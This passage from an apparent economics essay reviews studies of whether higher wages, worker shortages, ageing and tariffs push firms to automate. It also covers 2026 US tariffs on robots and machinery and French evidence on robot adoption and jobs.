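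Turkey's overall result covers very different firms. Of 465,587 Turkish manufacturers, only 716 had ever imported a robot, but these included 258 of the 2,006 firms with at least 250 workers. A workshop with ten employees doesn't have enough work for a robot, however much wages rise. The response was also stronger in industries with more competition, where firms are less able to raise prices to cover higher wages.

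The direction of the large Turkish firms' response is more reliable than its estimated size. Akgunduz and colleagues report that each one-point increase in the share of minimum-wage workers raised a large firm's probability of importing robots by 2.7% in one part of their paper and by 2% in another. If those are percentage points, a firm with 40% of its staff on the minimum wage would be 80 to 108 points more likely to import a robot than one with none, which is not believable when only 13% of large firms import robots.

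Similar kinds of firms respond in each country. Freeman (2020) found larger effects in China among large firms, in labour-intensive industries and in industries with much routine work. A robot in these factories can replace many hours of predictable labour, so the break-even wage is low.

Much other physical work is far from that point. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. It estimates that they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks, and that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past. A 10% wage rise makes a robot more competitive by about as much as a 9% fall in its cost. That is enough to change a close decision, but not to justify buying a robot that costs twice as much as the worker.

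### When workers disappear: the end of the Bracero programme

Minimum wages make workers more expensive without making them scarce. Farms, however, have faced sudden shortages of workers. The best known followed the end of the Bracero programme, which brought Mexicans to the United States for seasonal farm work. The US government ended the programme in 1964, partly because it hoped farmers would then have to pay Americans more.

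*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compares US states that had relied heavily on Mexican farm workers under the bracero programme with states that had not. After the programme ended in 1964, farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost these workers. Farmers used machines where suitable ones existed. Researchers in California had already developed a mechanical tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough to be picked by it, but few growers wanted the machine while they could hire Mexican pickers. Within a few years of the programme's end, nearly all of the state's tomatoes for canning and sauce were harvested by machine. No comparable machine could pick asparagus or strawberries, and farmers grew less of them.

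San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, found that the shortage also led to a sharp increase in patents for the crops that had depended most on Bracero workers. The new machines offset only part of farm owners' losses, and the value of farms still fell.

A shortage of workers can push a firm to automate and still leave it less competitive. Suppose an American tomato grower can have a crate picked by a worker for $10 or by a machine for $15. The grower hires workers. Then workers become scarce, and it would take $20 a crate to attract enough of them, so the grower buys the machine. Picking a crate now costs $5 less than it would with workers, but $5 more than it used to. A foreign grower who can still pay workers $10 a crate now has a $5 advantage.

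The evidence supports part of the claim that cheap labour is a crutch, since firms do automate more when labour costs more. But that doesn't mean they benefit from a wage rise. A firm that was already using the cheapest method will normally have higher costs afterwards, even if it responds as well as it can. A firm ends up with lower costs only if the wage rise leads someone to invent a machine that costs less to use than workers did at the old wage, or if its managers had overlooked a machine that was already worth buying. Either can happen, but a government that raises labour costs to modernise its industry is relying on one of them.

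### A flood and an ageing workforce

The Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black farm workers out of the cotton counties of the American South, and many never came back. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar counties nearby that stayed dry. Landowners in the flooded counties gradually used more machinery and less labour. They could plough with tractors, but a mechanical cotton picker did not reach the market until the 1940s.

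The landowners had not wanted this change, and they tried to stop workers from leaving because they profited from cheap labour. Their resistance fits the tomato example, which shows that a farm can become more modern while its owner becomes worse off, at least for a time. The flood is a less clean experiment than the end of a migration programme, because it also damaged land and buildings, and some landowners had to replace their equipment anyway.

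Ageing makes workers scarce much more slowly. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) argue that middle-aged and younger people do most manual factory work, so an ageing population creates a shortage of workers for the jobs that robots can do. They find that ageing explains roughly a third of the differences between countries in industrial robot adoption. Countries that aged faster also patented more automation technology, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools.

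In those countries, productivity improved and labour's share of income fell in the industries best suited to automation. Wages can rise or fall when output grows and labour's share shrinks. If an industry's income grows from 100 to 120 and labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, workers receive 66 instead of 60. If the share falls to 45%, they receive 54.

Ageing countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea also have large car and electronics industries, which use robots in every country, so comparing whole countries is less convincing than comparing neighbouring counties. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also found a stronger response to ageing in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers, so the argument does not rest only on national totals. Adding workers has the opposite effect, according to research by Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler cited by Hémous and colleagues. When a German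 policy settled immigrants in particular areas, the extra workers discouraged automation patents there.

The farm and ageing studies show that a shortage of workers can lead to automation even when measured wages hardly change. Employers who look only at the going wage may therefore underestimate how much a shortage will change their industry. The studies also show that the response depends on which machines are available. American tomato growers had a harvester nearly ready, but there is no comparable machine yet for fitting cables inside cars. A country that suddenly needs hundreds of thousands of people for that work is therefore more likely to produce fewer cars than to automate.

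### Does this apply to AI that does desk work?

Farm machines and factory robots are large purchases that firms must use for years, whereas a company can rent an AI agent for one task and cancel the next day. Small firms in Turkey did not automate in response to higher wages, but AI agents could let small firms respond to higher office wages as easily as large ones.

The nearest direct evidence is about ordinary computing. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* compares American workplaces in neighbouring counties across state borders. After a large rise in the state minimum wage, workplaces' information technology budgets grew by about 0.5% of revenue relative to those across the border, a 22% increase on the earlier average of 2.3% of revenue. This suggests that employers turn to software as well as robots when wages rise. But the larger budgets could pay for either software that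 replaces clerks or software that helps them work faster.

Higher wages can even discourage firms from buying technology that needs a low-paid worker to run it. Suppose an experienced clerk handles a claim for $30, and a program lets a beginner on the minimum wage do it for $15 in wages and $10 in software. The firm saves $5 per claim by using the program. If a new minimum wage raises the beginner's wages to $21 and the experienced clerk's pay stays the same, using the program costs $1 more than paying the experienced clerk.

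AI agents have the same problem when someone has to check their work. In the earlier example, each attempt cost $2, a person earning $40 an hour spent 15 minutes checking it, and half of attempts succeeded, so each success cost $24. If a person would take an hour to do the task, the agent saves $16. At a wage of $60 an hour, each success costs $34 and the agent saves $26. The $20 wage increase adds only $10 to the saving because checking also becomes more expensive.

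The results for high-skill wages are the least likely to carry over to AI. In Hémous and colleagues' data, high engineering wages discourage automation because factories need engineers to run the machines. An AI agent that designs parts competes with engineers, so high engineering wages should encourage firms to adopt it, the opposite of their result. When engineers use AI as a tool, the effect could go either way.

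AI may also change which jobs employers most want to automate. In LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026), the economist Jonas Loebbing explains his research with Acemoglu on why past automation hit middle-paid workers hardest. The usual explanation is that their routine tasks were the easiest to automate. Acemoglu and Loebbing add that these tasks may also have been the most profitable to automate. Replacing a very low-paid worker saves little, and machines could not do the most complex work cheaply. AI that can do complex work would give employers a reason to automate the best-paid jobs too.

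A more basic reason for caution about using the old elasticities is that wages matter most when a person and a machine cost about the same, and on many desk tasks they don't. If an AI system can reliably do a $40 task for $4, the employer will want it whether the wage is $30 or $50. If the system can't do the task, no wage will make it worth buying. The jump in AI agents' success on freelance projects since 2025 did more to make the agents worth hiring than any plausible change in freelancers' pay could have. For desk work, wages probably influence what AI companies choose to build more than what employers choose to buy. Factory work is still much closer to the conditions in the minimum-wage studies, because automating it costs enough for wages to decide whether firms do it.

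### What happened to the workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied robot adoption but, as Lichtenberg notes, did not try to measure whether displaced workers found other jobs or what those jobs paid. Robert Seamans, a co-author of the study, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not imply that minimum wages are "inherently harmful". He recommends retraining and other help for workers as firms modernise.

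In Nain and Wang's brief for the Cato Institute, a 10% increase in automation patents after a minimum-wage rise was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the share of employment held by workers in routine jobs who had never been to college, and a fall of 1.2 points in their share of wages. According to another Cato Institute brief, which used American data for 1980 to 2015, a $1 higher minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable by 0.43 points.

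The share of workers in routine jobs can fall whether or not those workers end up worse off. If 100 of a town's 1,000 workers do routine jobs and other employers create 100 new non-routine jobs, the routine share drops from 10% to about 9% without anyone losing work. If the 100 routine workers instead move into care work at the same pay, they may be no worse off, but the share drops to zero, just as it would if they all lost their jobs and stayed unemployed.

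*The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2020) found that after minimum-wage rises in the United States, low-wage routine jobs disappeared while low-wage jobs that involve dealing with people increased. In the decade after the financial crisis, the new jobs no longer made up for all the losses. These findings are about the number of jobs, not who gets them, and a machine operator who loses a job at 55 may not be the person hired for a new one in a café.

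Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured the effect of robots on local labour markets in the United States, regardless of why firms bought them. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. So at least some displaced workers, or others who would have taken similar jobs, did not find new work nearby. These figures do not count people who moved away and found jobs elsewhere.

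Studies of firms that automate also miss the firms that responded to higher wages by closing or moving abroad. If a wage rise leads one factory to buy a robot and another to shut, a count of robots includes only the first, although the closure matters just as much to a country that wants to keep its industry. To learn how automation prompted by higher wages affects workers, researchers would have to follow individual workers for years, including those whose factories closed.

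## Do tariffs make firms automate?

Governments use tariffs to stop factories from closing or moving abroad when labour is expensive, and Vance and Lutnick both expected the factories that tariffs brought back to be full of robots. A tariff on a product affects automation indirectly, by changing how much the home factory sells, what it pays for workers, materials and machines, how much competition it faces, and how confident its owner is about the future. It doesn't directly change how much a machine saves. In the earlier example, the $20 machine saves the home factory $100 a unit whether the competing import costs $100 or $200.

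### Sales, shelter and the price of materials

Sales matter because many machines cost the same however many units a factory makes. Take a machine that costs $60,000 a year and saves an hour of labour, worth $30, on each unit. It breaks even at 2,000 units a year, so a factory that sells 1,500 would lose $15,000 a year by buying it. If a tariff on imports lifts sales to 2,500 units, the machine saves $15,000 a year. If many factories expand at once and have to offer $40 an hour to find workers, the machine breaks even at only 1,500 units.

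A high tariff can also let a factory put off modernising. In the $100 example, the home factory needed a 25% tariff with the machine and 125% without it, so the owner has to automate or close under a 25% tariff but can keep the old methods under a 125% one. Even behind the higher tariff, automating would add $100 a unit to profits, so a well-run firm would do it anyway, particularly if a domestic rival might do it first. The danger is greatest in industries with few domestic competitors, where managers are under less pressure to change.

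Tariffs on materials take back some of the protection that a tariff on the product gives. Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, trace this idea to work by the economists Balassa and Corden in the 1960s. The usual measure is

effective protection = (tariff on product − materials' share × tariff on materials) ÷ (1 − materials' share)

In the $100 example, materials are 60% of the import's price. A home factory that sells at that price and pays the same for materials has $40 a unit left for labour, machines and profit. The table shows how tariffs change that amount.

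| Tariff on product | Tariff on materials | Left for labour, machines and profit | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40 | 0% |
| 25% | None | $65 | 62.5% |
| 25% | 25% | $50 | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | $35 | −12.5% |

With a 50% tariff on its materials, the factory is worse off than it would be with no tariffs at all. A machine may still be the cheapest way to make the product, but the owner has less money to buy one and less reason to stay in business.

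### Waiting to see what happens

Doubt about whether a tariff will last can stop a firm from buying a machine that looks like a good investment. Suppose a machine costs $100,000. If the tariff stays, the machine brings in $180,000, a gain of $80,000. If a later government removes the tariff, the factory closes and the owner gets back only $20,000, a loss of $80,000. If the tariff has a 70% chance of staying, buying now gains $32,000 on average.

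The owner could instead wait a year and buy only if the tariff is still there. Losing a year's use of the machine might cut the gain to $65,000, but the owner no longer risks a loss. Waiting gains $45,500 on average, so the owner waits.

Uncertainty about tariffs can lead some firms to postpone buying machines, but it can also lead others to buy them. A firm that depends on imports could face a sudden tariff even if it puts off investing. A carmaker that imports its wiring, for example, can remove that risk by buying the wiring at home. Domestic wiring costs more, which gives the supplier a reason to automate.

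### Uncertainty and robots in American industry

Firooz, Leduc and colleagues (2025), in *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?*, tested whether American industries respond in this way. Their study, for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, draws on a longer article by Firooz, Leduc and Liu. They measured trade policy uncertainty, meaning doubt among firms about future tariffs and trade rules, with an index based on news coverage. They then combined changes in the index with each industry's dependence on imported inputs in 2004, the first year of their data:

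exposure = change in uncertainty × imported inputs as a share of output in 2004

If imported inputs were worth 20% of output in one industry and 5% in another, the same rise in uncertainty would increase the first industry's measured exposure four times as much. Each industry's share of imported inputs is fixed at its 2004 level, so its measured exposure does not fall just because its firms later bring production home.

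When uncertainty rose, the more exposed industries cut their imported inputs and increased their robots per thousand workers by more than other industries did. Their labour productivity also improved relative to the others. Relative employment hardly changed, which Firooz and colleagues attribute to automation creating some jobs while removing others. The increase in robots per worker therefore came from more robots rather than fewer workers.

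Firooz and colleagues warn that some of their estimates are imprecise and that more data would help. Their data end in 2022, so they cover the trade conflict between the United States and China in the late 2010s but not the record uncertainty of April 2025. Uncertainty was high in 2018 and 2019 partly because the United States was raising tariffs, and industries that import many inputs probably paid more of them. Even with statistical controls, it is therefore hard to tell whether firms were responding to uncertainty about future tariffs or to the tariffs they were already paying.

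### A permanent tariff

In *Tariffs, Automation, and Business Dynamism*, Auray, Devereux and Eyquem (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They add a permanent tariff to a model of an open economy in which new firms can enter, some firms export, and either workers or robots can do routine tasks.

A tariff shifts spending to domestic producers, and for a while more new firms enter. But each firm produces less, and trade shrinks. Firms' costs also fall relative to consumer prices, which makes automation less attractive, so production shifts persistently towards workers who do routine tasks.

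Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a robot $12. A tariff raises consumer prices by 5%, and the price of robots rises with them, to $12.60. If wages rise by only 2%, to $30.60, the worker becomes cheaper relative to the robot, and a firm that was close to automating may keep the worker. The lower output per firm would also make a machine harder to justify.

Routine workers do well in this economy because they face less automation, spend less on retraining, and get a share of the tariff revenue, which the model's government pays out to households. Workers who do non-routine tasks see their wages squeezed. This result should appeal more to a politician who wants tariffs to protect routine factory jobs than to Vance.

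Auray and colleagues report that evidence from the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 supports two parts of their model: the shift of tasks between robots and workers, and the timing of new firms' entry. It is less certain that the effect lasts, since they found in an earlier version of the paper that tariffs slowed automation only temporarily. In that version they also warned against treating tariffs as a simple way to rebuild industry.

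### How both results could be right

The two studies ask different questions.

| | Firooz and colleagues | Auray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Doubt about future trade policy | A permanent tariff |
| What they compare | Industries that depend more or less on imported inputs | A whole economy with and without the tariff |
| Main evidence | US industry data, 2004–2022 | An economic model, with support from the 2018–2019 tariffs |
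| Effect on automation | More in exposed industries, relative to others | Less |

Firms can plan for a permanent tariff. If a carmaker knows that imported wiring will always cost 15% more, it can compare prices and may keep importing. If it fears a 100% tariff next month, it may pay extra for a domestic supplier as insurance. That supplier is replacing imports from a low-wage country, so it has an unusually strong reason to save labour. A general tariff also diverts spending to domestic firms that have no such reason.

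Comparing industries also hides any effect that they all share. Suppose uncertainty makes the most exposed industries buy 5% fewer robots than they otherwise would, and the rest 15% fewer. Because the drop is 10 percentage points smaller in the exposed industries, a study like Firooz and colleagues' would record more automation there, even though the country as a whole bought fewer robots. Firooz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite earlier research finding that trade policy uncertainty reduces total investment and production.

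So their results are useful for predicting which industries will automate when trade policy becomes unpredictable, but not whether the whole country will. The results from Auray and colleagues apply to the whole country, but they depend more on assumptions. Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that American firms installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before. Tariffs and uncertainty both rose sharply that year, but robots were also improving, and one national total isn't enough to separate the causes.

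### Jobs after the 2018 tariffs

In 2018, the United States imposed tariffs on washing machines and solar panels, then on steel and aluminium, and then on a wide range of Chinese goods. Most of the taxed imports were materials, parts and machinery that American manufacturers used. Other countries, especially China, retaliated with tariffs on American exports.

Flaaen and Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, separated three ways these tariffs could affect manufacturing. They calculated each industry's exposure to each of the three and compared monthly employment, output and prices in more and less exposed industries. The table gives the difference in employment between an industry more exposed than three quarters of industries and one more exposed than only a quarter.

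| Effect of the tariffs | Measure of exposure | Difference in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from imports | Share of the home market that new US tariffs covered | +0.4% |
| More expensive inputs | Share of the industry's costs subject to new US tariffs | −1.3% |
| Retaliation | Share of the industry's shipments subject to new foreign tariffs | −0.9% |
| All three | | −1.8% |

In an industry with 100,000 workers, tariff protection would add 400 jobs, while higher input costs and retaliation would remove 2,200. The gain from protection is doubtful because Flaaen and Pierce could not estimate it precisely. Factory prices rose by 2.9% in the more exposed industry, entirely because of input costs.

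Output showed no clear response to the tariffs, even though employment was lower. Flaaen and Pierce point out that manufacturers still had a historically large backlog of orders to fill from before the tariffs, which is a simpler explanation than automation. Unemployment also rose in counties more exposed to input costs or retaliation, so displaced factory workers did not quickly find other jobs.

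When Flaaen and Pierce added a measure of trade policy uncertainty to their analysis, their results held. This suggests that the tariffs themselves caused the job losses, which fits Firooz and colleagues' finding that uncertainty had little effect on relative employment.

Like Firooz and colleagues, Flaaen and Pierce compare industries, so they don't estimate how many jobs the tariffs created or destroyed in total. They also cover only the short term. Factories take years to build, so a study that ends in 2019 would miss most of the new plants that tariffs were supposed to encourage. But the losses from expensive inputs come quickly, and some of the affected firms may close before the new plants open.

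### Does foreign competition make firms innovate?

If tariffs shelter firms that would otherwise modernise, more import competition should lead firms to innovate. Economists tested this using the rapid growth of Chinese exports after the 1990s, and found different results in Europe and the United States.

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) studied twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. Firms that faced more Chinese competition filed more patents, used more information technology and became more productive. Jobs also moved from less advanced firms to more advanced ones. Bloom and colleagues attributed 14% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports. To check that the imports were the cause, they used the end of quotas on particular products, mostly textiles and clothing, after China joined the World Trade Organization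 in 2001. Campbell and Mau (2021) re-examined the patent results and did not find them robust, so the argument now depends more on the evidence on information technology and productivity.

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched three decades of American patents to the companies that owned them. Companies that faced the largest growth in Chinese competition sold less, earned less, spent less on research and produced fewer patents. The fall was larger among companies that were initially less profitable and less capital-intensive.

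Competition gives a firm a stronger motive to innovate but leaves it with less money to do so. A profitable firm close to the best in its industry may be able to respond by investing, while a weak one cuts its research budget. The American results on weaker firms fit this explanation, as does the movement of jobs in Europe towards advanced firms. Differences between the industries that China entered may also have contributed.

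A tariff could therefore make a strong firm complacent and keep a weak one in business long enough to modernise. A government that taxes all imports of a product can't choose which of them it helps. However, neither study is direct evidence on robots. A patent may protect a new fabric or a better battery, neither of which replaces a worker. The European data on information technology come closer to automation, but an office computer often helps a worker do a job rather than replacing them.

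### US tariffs in December 2026

The legal basis of American tariffs has changed repeatedly in 2026. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers (McClelland and Wong, *TPC Tariff Tracker*, 2026). Trump replaced them with a temporary 10% duty, which expired on 24 July, and then with duties on about 60 economies that the administration accuses of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour (The Straits Times, *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?*, 2026).

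On 25 November, the US Trade Representative's office (USTR, 2026) found that unfair practices in 14 economies had produced excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed another set of duties (The Korea Times, *US proposes tariffs over excess production*, 2026). The table combines these reports with industry-specific rates from the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*.

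| Goods | Tariff | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most goods from about 60 economies | 10% or 12.5% | In force |
| Chinese goods covered by tariffs from Trump's first term | About 25% | In force |
| Steel and aluminium | 50% | In force |
| Goods made mainly of steel or aluminium | 25%, with exceptions | In force |
| Cars | 25%, or 15% from Japan, South Korea and the EU | In force |
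| Goods from 14 economies with alleged excess capacity | 10% to 20% under trade deals, up to 40% without them | Proposed, with a hearing on 25 January 2027 |

The proposed duties would replace the 10% or 12.5% duties wherever the proposed rate is higher. For Chinese goods, they would be added to the first-term tariffs. Goods already subject to an industry tariff, such as steel, would be exempt.

The effective tariff rate, which is tariff revenue as a share of the value of all imports, is about 7%. That is roughly three times the level before April 2025 but far below the 20% or so that Trump's announcements that month would have produced (Krugman, *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, 2026). In July, Fitch Ratings estimated the rate at 7.4% (Business Today, *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4%*, 2026). The average is low partly because electronics and semiconductors are largely exempt and make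 up a growing share of imports.

The proposals would leave some investors unsure which tariff rate to plan for. Vietnam would face a 20% tariff if it completes a trade deal and 35% if it does not. The $100 product would therefore cost an American buyer $120 or $135 if it came from Vietnam. The automated home factory can make it for $125, so whether that factory is worth building depends on how the trade talks end. China's proposed rate would rise from 20% to 40% if its truce with the United States, which expires on 10 January, breaks down.

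Analysts at the bank ING, quoted in The Korea Times, observed that American protectionism was becoming harder to undo even as its legal justification kept changing. An owner who expects some tariff to survive, whatever its legal basis, has less reason to wait. But Republicans have just lost both houses of Congress, and 62% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported efforts to repeal the tariffs.

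The Straits Times reports signs of a recovery in American manufacturing, but also that many economists think expensive imported materials and constant tariff announcements have discouraged hiring and investment. York and Durante, of the Tax Foundation, a conservative-leaning research group, estimate that the new tariffs will reduce the country's capital stock (its buildings, machines and other equipment) by 0.3% in the long run, and hours worked by the equivalent of 345,000 full-time jobs, or roughly 0.2% of American employment. On these estimates, the economy becomes slightly smaller but the amount of capital per worker hardly changes.

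### Taxing the machines

A tariff on finished products raises the price of competing imports, but a tariff on machinery raises American factories' own costs. A factory in Vietnam can buy the same machine without paying the American duty. If high-cost countries need machines to compete, taxing those machines works against the policy of bringing factories home.

American firms can't easily avoid tariffs on imported machines by buying domestic ones. Sun (2026) reports in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion in machine tools it used in 2025. American machine makers would have to raise output by 63% to 83% to replace those imports. They build many simpler milling machines and lathes, but Sun found no American company making precision grinders or the heaviest forging presses in volume. New producers would need skilled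 workers, as well as metal castings and components, many of which are imported.

Robots and other factory machines became subject to the metal tariffs because they contain a lot of steel and aluminium. In April 2026 Trump temporarily set the rate for fixed industrial machinery at 15%, instead of the 25% on other goods made mainly of those metals. The lower rate covers industrial robots and metal-cutting machining centres, according to AEC's *New Section 232 Proclamation Reshapes Tariff Treatment* (2026), a guide for American aluminium companies. The 15% includes the normal customs duty and applies to the full value of the machine, not just its metal. It falls to 10% if the metal comes from the United States, and there is no metal tariff if steel or aluminium makes up less than 15% of the machine's weight. Any tariff on Chinese goods from Trump's first term is added to these rates, so the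 total tariff on a Chinese robot could be about 40%.

The robot in the earlier example has a $50,000 arm and costs $6 an hour. If only the arm is imported, the tariff changes the hourly cost as follows.

| Tariff on the $50,000 arm | Extra purchase cost | Hourly cost of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6.00 |
| 15% | $7,500 | $6.19 |
| 25% | $12,500 | $6.31 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $6.50 |

Few factories would decide against a robot over 19 cents an hour. The tariff matters more when the imported machine makes up most of the investment. An imported machining centre cost about $196,000 on average in 2024, by Sun's figures, so a 15% tariff adds $29,400. American machine makers may also raise their prices once imports become more expensive, so buying a domestic machine may not avoid the extra cost.

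Despite a 15% tariff, American machine tool orders rose 45% in the first nine months of 2026, to $5.76 billion, after three years of decline. Sun attributes the rise to demand from aerospace, power generation, munitions and shipbuilding. Strong demand can evidently outweigh a tariff of this size, though orders might have grown faster without it.

The lower rate on robots and machining centres ends on 31 December 2027, after which it rises to 25%. Firms therefore have a reason to order early, because waiting until 2028 would add $19,600 to the cost of an average imported machining centre. A rise in purchases before the deadline could look like a surge in automation when firms are only buying sooner than they had planned.

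The administration has accepted part of the case against taxing equipment. In a June 2026 proclamation, *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, Trump extended the 15% rate to farm equipment and temporarily reduced tariffs on mobile industrial machinery, partly on the grounds that construction equipment is essential to "the continued reindustrialization of our Nation".

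There is also a national security argument for taxing imported machines. On 28 October 2026 Trump signed a proclamation accepting a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The country needs these machines to build aircraft, ships and weapons, and American companies do not make enough of them. Stan reports that the proclamation also cites cybersecurity weaknesses in some foreign components. A country that relies on a rival for its machine tools might be unable to expand weapons production in a war, however cheap those tools are in peacetime.

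Robot suppliers and business groups doubt that tariffs would solve the problem. The Association for Advancing Automation, which represents the American robot industry, urged the government in its *A3 Section 232 Public Comment* not to tax imports from countries whose robots and components the industry depends on, and asked for a national robotics strategy instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, accepted targeted measures against China in its *Chamber Section 232 Robotics and Industrial Machinery Comments* but opposed blanket tariffs on machinery. Both groups represent companies that would pay the tariffs, but they describe the same dependence on imports that the government cites.

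In the October proclamation, Trump told Lutnick and the Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, which Sun calculates as 26 April 2027. He set no new tariff. If the talks fail, he could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American machine production. The existing 15% tariff on robots under the metal rules continues in the meantime. A manufacturer planning a factory for 2028 can expect the scheduled 25% on most imported robots, but can't yet know whether the government will add to it.

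## Do firms that automate gain output and jobs?

Vance and Lutnick assume that factories with robots will win orders and create good jobs. Firms that use robots do tend to grow faster than others. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Between 1998 and 2016, employment rose by over 50% at firms that had adopted robots by 1998 and fell by over 20% at firms that never used them. This comparison covers only about 100 firms that stayed in the survey throughout. But there would probably have been a gap even if the robots had no effect, because the firms that bought them were already different.

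### Why adopters look successful

Large, productive firms buy most robots. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) report in *Competing with Robots* that 13% of French manufacturers in the top 1% of their industry by sales bought a robot between 2010 and 2015, compared with almost none in the bottom fifth. In Spain, about 60% of manufacturers with more than 200 employees used robots in 2014, compared with only 20% of smaller ones. Spanish exporters were also more likely to adopt robots than equally productive firms that sold only at home. That difference shrinks or disappears when Koch and colleagues compare firms with the same output, so how much a firm sells seems to matter more than whether it exports.

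Firms also tend to buy robots when business is good. Suppose a firm with 100 workers wins orders that would require 40 more. It buys robots that do the work of 15 people and hires 25. A study that compares it with a firm whose orders haven't changed will show that the firm with robots increased its workforce by 25%, even though it would have hired 15 more people without them.

In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) found this pattern among French firms. In the years before a firm imported its first robot, its sales and workforce each grew about 9% more than those of other firms in its industry. Its lead in employment widened a little more in the year after the purchase, then began to shrink.

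### Three studies of French factories

Three groups of economists have studied French manufacturers and reached different conclusions about jobs.

Acemoglu and colleagues used customs records, tax files, a government survey and robot suppliers' client lists to identify 598 robot buyers among 55,390 firms. The buyers made up 1% of firms but employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Between 2010 and 2015, their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew 20% more than that of other firms, and their total hours worked grew 11% more. The comparison adjusts for differences in size, productivity, industry and location, but not for a surge in an individual firm's orders.

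A rise of 10 percentage points in robot adoption among a French firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in the firm's own employment. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if firms with a fifth of an industry's workers adopt robots, those firms add 0.7% to industry employment, but job losses at their competitors reduce it by 3.9%, a net loss of 3.2%. The net loss is about 1.2% when the analysis uses broader industry categories. Neither figure includes jobs that cheaper goods might create in other industries.

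*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) covers nearly all factory equipment from 1995 to 2017, including conveyors, automatic machine tools and textile machinery as well as robots. To separate the effect of machines from that of demand, it uses changes at foreign machine makers. For example, a French food company that bought Dutch machines in the late 1990s will probably buy from the same suppliers again. If Dutch suppliers later win customers in other European countries, their machines have probably become better or cheaper, which gives the French company a reason to invest that is unrelated to demand for its own products.

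Firms with improving suppliers invested more, sold more and hired more. A 1% increase in equipment raised a firm's employment by 0.37% and its sales by a similar amount. Employment fell slightly at competing French firms but rose across the whole industry, by 0.93% for each 1% of extra equipment. Aghion and colleagues found no sign that firms with improving suppliers had been growing faster beforehand. The method would still mislead if demand boomed in France and its neighbours at the same time, although the results changed little when the researchers compared only firms in the same narrow industry.

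Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied 57,110 firms from 1994 to 2013, of which 859 imported robots. A simple comparison again shows higher employment at firms that had adopted robots. To remove the influence of demand, they calculated how exposed each firm was to robots at the start:

exposure = share of the firm's jobs that robots could do × robots' share of capital at other firms in its industry

Jobs such as welding, painting and assembly count as ones that robots could do. Both parts of the measure date from the beginning of the study, so a later rush of orders can't affect them. More exposed firms were more likely to import robots, and they lost jobs relative to less exposed firms. For example, a typical maker of car parts lost 0.3% of its jobs a year relative to a typical winemaker because of its greater exposure. Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate that robots reduced employment by 2.8%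 a year at the firms that adopted them. Value added per worker rose, but sales did not clearly rise.

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues | Bonfiglioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010–2015 | 1995–2017 | 1994–2013 |
| Measure of automation | Robot purchases | Industrial equipment of most kinds | Robot imports |
| How they deal with demand | Compare firms of similar size and productivity | Use improvements at foreign machine makers | Use firms' exposure to robots at the start |
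| Jobs at firms that automate | 11% more hours over five years | 0.37% more for each 1% of extra equipment | 2.8% fewer a year |
| Jobs in the whole industry | 3.2% fewer | 0.93% more for each 1% of extra equipment | Not estimated |

### Why the French results conflict

The studies reach different results partly because they count different machines. Aghion and colleagues cite an estimate that robots make up less than 0.3% of factories' spending on equipment. A robot arm is designed to do what a person's arm does, whereas a faster oven may let the same bakers bake more bread. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widened their measure to include other machines for lifting, loading and welding, the estimated job losses roughly halved and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

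This can't be the whole explanation, because Aghion and colleagues studied imported robots separately and found that employment rose after firms bought them. But for robots they relied on the timing of purchases rather than on changes at foreign suppliers, so a boom in demand could have caused both the purchase and the hiring.

The job losses that Bonfiglioli and colleagues found are just as large among exposed firms that never imported a robot. Those firms may have bought robots from French dealers, or lost orders to competitors that had robots. But factories with many unskilled production workers may also have been shrinking for some other reason. Bonfiglioli and colleagues allowed for differences in imports between industries, which makes foreign competition a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. When they measured exposure with American robot data instead of French data, the job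 losses disappeared, though the American data divide manufacturing into only 13 broad sectors.

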